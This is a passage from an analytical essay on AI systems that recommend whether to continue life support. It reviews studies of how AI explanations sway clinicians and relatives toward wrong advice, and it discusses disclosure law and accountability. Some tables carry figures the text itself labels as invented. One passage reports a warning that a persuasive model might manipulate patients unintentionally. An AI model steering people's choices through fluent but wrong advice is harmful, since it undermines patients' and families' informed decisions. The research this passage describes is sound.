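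A default is also a poor guide to how a product responds once someone states a preference. Claude and Gemini had the same default of 2, but Claude moved in the expected direction more often. Responsiveness matters more than the default when a patient's wishes are known, but the constructed patient's wishes are unknown, so the default could decide what the system recommends.

Because instructions and updates can also change a model's advice, a label should cover the exact version a hospital uses. A more useful label for intensive care might read (with invented results):

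> This version was tested in September 2026 with this hospital's instructions, on 40 cases of patients on ventilators, with each question repeated ten times. When the patient's wishes were unknown, it recommended continuing treatment in 22 cases, a time-limited trial in 13 and withdrawing treatment in 5. When the patient would refuse life with the expected disability, it still recommended continuing in 9 cases. The tests did not cover children, patients with brain injury, or decisions made when the unit is full.

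The nine cases are the most important result because in each the system recommended treatment the patient would refuse. A summary that called the product "moderately aggressive" would hide them.

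## Checking how explanations affect clinicians and patients

A hospital with such a label knows how often a product recommends treatment that the patient would refuse, but not whether the surrogate or the doctors would notice. An explanation might help them reject bad advice, or it might make the bad advice more persuasive. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice can separate these two effects, and researchers have run several with clinicians.

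### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. In two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six more, three with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw images explaining each prediction. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

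| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But the explanations should have made the errors easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

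Language models explain their output in prose, which might work better than a coloured image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | How often the advice was right | Change in doctors' accuracy (points) | Doctors who followed it when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
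|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | +2.5 | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

For the ranked list, the table counts only the first diagnosis. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors find the model's mistakes. Their figures support this when the comparison is with the ranked list, but doctors followed wrong advice just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation.

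Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage over the plain format persisted when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice mattered most. GPT-4 alone also scored higher than every group of radiologists, so the average radiologist would have done better by always agreeing with it.

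The problem found with the ranked list could also affect trade-off explanations, because they list options too. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The constructed patient's team might similarly overlook a three-day trial with stronger pain relief if the explanation mentions only continuing treatment, a one-week trial and withdrawal.

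Other evidence is mixed. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and only slightly further, to 88.5%, when they also saw explanations. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The imaging review judged only eight of its studies, about one in six, to have a low risk of bias.

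### The same explanation in other hands

A surrogate knows less about medicine than a radiologist and may respond differently. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to decide whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a range of skin diseases. Each person saw 12 images. The AI's advice came with a confidence level alone, a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

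The public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions, raising accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Advice with only a confidence level raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 points when wrong. The overall gain therefore depended on the AI being right for 10 of the 12 images. At these rates, advice with a written explanation would reduce the public's accuracy overall if the AI was right less than about 61% of the time (21.1 ÷ 34.5).

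Advice about life support could easily fall below such a figure. If a hospital's default weights suit only half its patients, half the recommendations based on them may be wrong for the patient, even when every forecast is accurate. The effect might be larger or smaller for these decisions, but a fluent explanation would still make the advice more convincing to patients for whom it is wrong.

Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues infer that expertise protected them. In MIT's account, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author says that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, and medical students who did the doctors' task relied on the AI more than the doctors did. But without AI, the doctors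 identified the disease on their first guess only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy could not fall much further, so its stability is weak evidence that they resisted bad advice.

Whether doctors see the AI's answer before giving their own may also matter. Half the participants answered first, and half saw the AI's answer first. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Each of the eight groups had about 19 doctors, so that is a difference of three or four people. Final accuracy didn't depend on the order. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis.

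For a diagnosis, then, either order can be justified, because an early suggestion can alert the doctor to a disease they would have missed. But a surrogate's main task is to report what the patient cared about, and a recommendation can't help them remember that. So it seems better to ask the constructed patient's surrogate about the patient first and show the system's advice afterwards.

### Closer to the intensive care decision

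Some experiments have tested treatment decisions instead of diagnosis. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for simulated patients with sepsis. Their first prescriptions varied widely, although they all had the same information. After seeing the AI's suggestion, they changed the dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

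Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice that differed in how much of the reasoning they left to the physicians. Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have scored by always following it. Those who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

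This result suggests that leaving more of the reasoning to the doctor is not always better. A plain recommendation may have given the physicians something definite to disagree with. A trade-off explanation should therefore probably state a recommendation, as the example for the constructed patient did, as well as lay out the options.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, found that showing clinicians what their peers had done led many to second-guess their first choice. This could help a doctor who has overlooked an option, but it is also a reason not to treat the percentages in the Dutch tool as neutral information.

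None of these experiments tested a decision that depended on values. They scored answers against a known diagnosis, a judgment of safety or a best treatment. Such scoring can rely on a high level of agreement among doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2025) reports 93% agreement with its ratings of the AI's advice as safe or unsafe when other doctors tried its six sepsis cases. For the constructed patient, by contrast, the Dutch doctors' weights predict a split of 30%, 46% and 24% among three options.

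The percentages and the finding that experts resist errors therefore can't carry over to decisions about life support. A radiologist can check a wrong diagnosis against the scan, but a doctor who reads that survival is worth 50 days of suffering can check that only against what the surrogate says about the patient. Doctors may not learn from experience either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, and there is usually no such evidence after a ventilator is withdrawn.

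### What decision aids achieve

Research on patient decision aids has dealt with values for much longer. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or programs that describe the options, give the chances of each outcome and help people work out what matters to them. The current Cochrane review, by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), covers 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, and they felt better informed and clearer about what mattered to them.

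These results support most parts of a trade-off explanation, since a good decision aid also contains the options, outcomes and burdens. But decision aids are designed not to favour an option, so the trials provide little evidence about what happens when a program adds its own recommendation. Most participants were patients who could speak for themselves and had time to think, whereas the constructed patient's surrogate has to report the patient's values while the patient suffers.

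Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) ran an early trial of an AI-supported decision aid with 129 people who had advanced knee arthritis and were considering a joint replacement. The aid combined teaching material, questions about preferences and a personal forecast of surgical results. The comparison group received only teaching material. The group that used the aid scored about 20 points higher out of 100 on decision quality, a measure based on knowledge and preferences. The trial can't show how much of this difference came from the forecast, because the comparison group also didn't get the questions about preferences, which need no AI.

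### Advice about right and wrong

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found direct evidence that a chatbot's advice can change moral judgments. Participants read advice from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged a dilemma about such a sacrifice. Their judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but this can't have been true of all of them.

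The dilemmas were artificial, and the participants had nothing at stake. A daughter who has known her mother for fifty years may be harder to sway than a stranger considering a trolley problem. But she may also be exhausted, frightened and glad to share the responsibility, which could make her more open to advice. The experiment doesn't show which would matter more, but it suggests that asking relatives whether the advice influenced them is a poor way to find out.

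The way a system talks to people can influence them, as can its conclusion. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write conversations between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer in four styles. The paternalistic doctor decides for the patient, the informative one supplies facts, the interpretive one helps her discover her own values, and the deliberative one also argues about which values are worth having. Zohny and colleagues suggest that patients could choose the style they prefer, and they warn that a persuasive model might manipulate people unintentionally.

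The paternalistic doctor recommended removing the whole breast, while the deliberative one settled on removing only the tumour. GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so the priorities it invented for her may explain the difference. Still, a patient who picks a friendly or decisive manner from a menu might not expect that choice to affect which operation the system recommends.

### What to tell patients and families

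Zohny and colleagues note that some patients want a long discussion of their values, while others feel overwhelmed and prefer clear guidance from an expert. Pham (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, holds that whatever their preferences, patients should at least know that an AI system played a part in their care, what its limits and uncertainties are, and that they may seek a second opinion or another treatment.

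The advocacy group members surveyed about cancer screening also worried about hidden uncertainty. But neither they nor the surrogates asked about preference predictors had faced a system that recommended ending a relative's treatment.

For the hypothetical patient, the doctor could tell the surrogate in two sentences that a program contributed to the advice and that it had no information about the patient's wishes, then ask whether the surrogate wants the details. This respects relatives who don't want them. The doctor should always mention that the program lacked information about the patient's wishes, because otherwise the surrogate may not realise that the advice depends on information only they can give.

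### Four measures of success

How much people like an explanation isn't enough to show whether it informs or steers them. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, doctors found all three explanation formats about equally helpful, although accuracy differed across them. A study of explanations for life-support decisions could measure four things.

Knowledge is the simplest effect to check. After the surrogate reads the explanation, evaluators can ask roughly how many of 100 similar patients would survive under each option, and whose weights the system used.

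Decisional conflict is how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported someone feels about a choice. It is usually scored from 0 to 100, and a lower score is better only if the person has good reason to feel sure. According to Zewe, laypeople in the skin disease study were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model helped them, so a persuasive mistake could lower this score.

Whether the choice matches the patient's stated values matters more, but researchers can score this only when they know those values. They need to record the values before anyone sees the advice, since Krügel and colleagues' results suggest that people may adjust their opinions to fit it.

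The last measure is how many people change their choice when the model's default is reversed. If 70% of surrogates continue treatment when the system recommends it, and 40% do so when it recommends withdrawal for the same patient with the same forecast, the default is changing the choice of 30% of them. An explanation that informs people should reduce this gap. The gap would also shrink if everyone ignored the system, so researchers need to consider it alongside the match to values.

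### A small trial

A trial on cases like the constructed one could test this without deceiving anyone. Researchers would recruit people who have acted as surrogates and show each of them four cases of patients on ventilators. Every case would use the table of outcomes from the trade-off explanation and include clear statements by the patient. Two of the patients would have said they would go through months of suffering for a good chance of getting home, and two would have said they wouldn't accept even a few weeks of it.

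The system would base its recommendation on one of two default weights, chosen at random for each case. If certain survival with an acceptable life is worth 30 days of severe suffering, withdrawal scores better in the table; if it is worth 200 days, continuing with no set end scores better. Both recommendations are calculated correctly from the same forecast, and each suits two of the patients and conflicts with the wishes of the other two.

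Half the participants would see only the recommendation, and half would also see the trade-off explanation. All of them would write down a first choice, read the advice and choose again. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Final choices that match the patient's wishes | Default suits the patient | Default conflicts with the patient's wishes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
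| With trade-off explanation | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

In this example, the explanation cuts the default's influence by two thirds without making people ignore good advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 30 points to 10, the trial would need about 800 answers, or 200 people judging four cases each. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the researchers should recruit more people, perhaps 260.

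A fifth case would leave out the patient's wishes, as the constructed case does, and the researchers would record how many participants ask about them before choosing. They could repeat the trial with intensive care doctors, whose weaknesses may differ. They could also add a third group that sees a feature attribution, to find out whether the longer explanation is worth the reading time.

Success with imaginary patients would justify only a careful study on real wards, because reading about a patient is different from sitting beside a dying parent. That study couldn't reverse the default at random, because some families would then receive advice the hospital had reason to think wrong for their relative. It could keep the default the same while comparing explanations, and ask the surrogate about the patient's values before showing the advice.

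### What the law requires

EU and US rules require some disclosure, mostly about how a system works or whether one was used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output, including its accuracy and known limits. The people who oversee such a system must also be able to guard against relying on it too much. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

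The act also gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, but only for systems on the list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare. A system that recommends treatment for a patient already in intensive care would more likely count as a medical device, so the hypothetical patient's surrogate probably couldn't rely on this right.

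Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. This right would not normally apply when a doctor weighs a system's recommendation before deciding. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating a score can count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A ward that always followed the system's recommendation might therefore owe families an explanation.

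US federal law gives patients no general right to have medical AI explained, but it does encourage explanations to doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if those professionals can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Software that advises patients or families doesn't qualify for this exemption.

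Some states require disclosure of AI use to patients. California has required it since January 2025 for clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Texas has required health care providers since January 2026 to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A hospital could comply with such laws by giving the surrogate a form that says the hospital uses AI, without mentioning that a committee decided how much suffering survival is worth.

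### Who answers for the decision

Laws that rely on human oversight assume that the overseer will notice mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) points out that policy depends heavily on people and AI working well together, although it isn't yet clear from research when they do. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians lost about nine points of accuracy even though they were shown an image of the model's error. It would therefore be unfair to give a doctor a biased system with an explanation and blame only the doctor for the result.

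Gundersen and Bærøe describe two problems of accountability. After a mistake, it may be unclear whether the blame belongs to the doctor, the hospital that bought the system or its designers. And a doctor who can't tell how a system reached its output can't properly explain the decision to the patient. Gundersen and Bærøe argue that shared decision-making requires doctors to understand the benefits, the harms and the trade-offs between them, and to explain these clearly enough for the patient to take part, which a doctor can't do if the system shows only "continue treatment".

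A sensible rule is that people answer for what they could see and change. The developer would answer for the forecast, the tests behind it and any weights that users can't alter. The hospital would answer for choosing the product, setting the default weights, and checking the product and weights after every update. The doctor would answer for finding out what the patient valued, correcting the weights to match, and making the final recommendation to the family. The surrogate would answer only for reporting the patient's wishes honestly.

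Suppose the constructed patient's doctors withdraw the ventilator on the system's advice, and a month later someone finds a letter in which the patient wrote that they would accept any disability to live another summer. If nobody had asked the relatives about the patient's wishes, the doctors would be at fault, however good the forecast was. If they had asked everyone they could and recorded the answers, they would have made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong. If the system had treated the expected disability as worse than death and its screen didn't show this, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever chose that weight and hid it.
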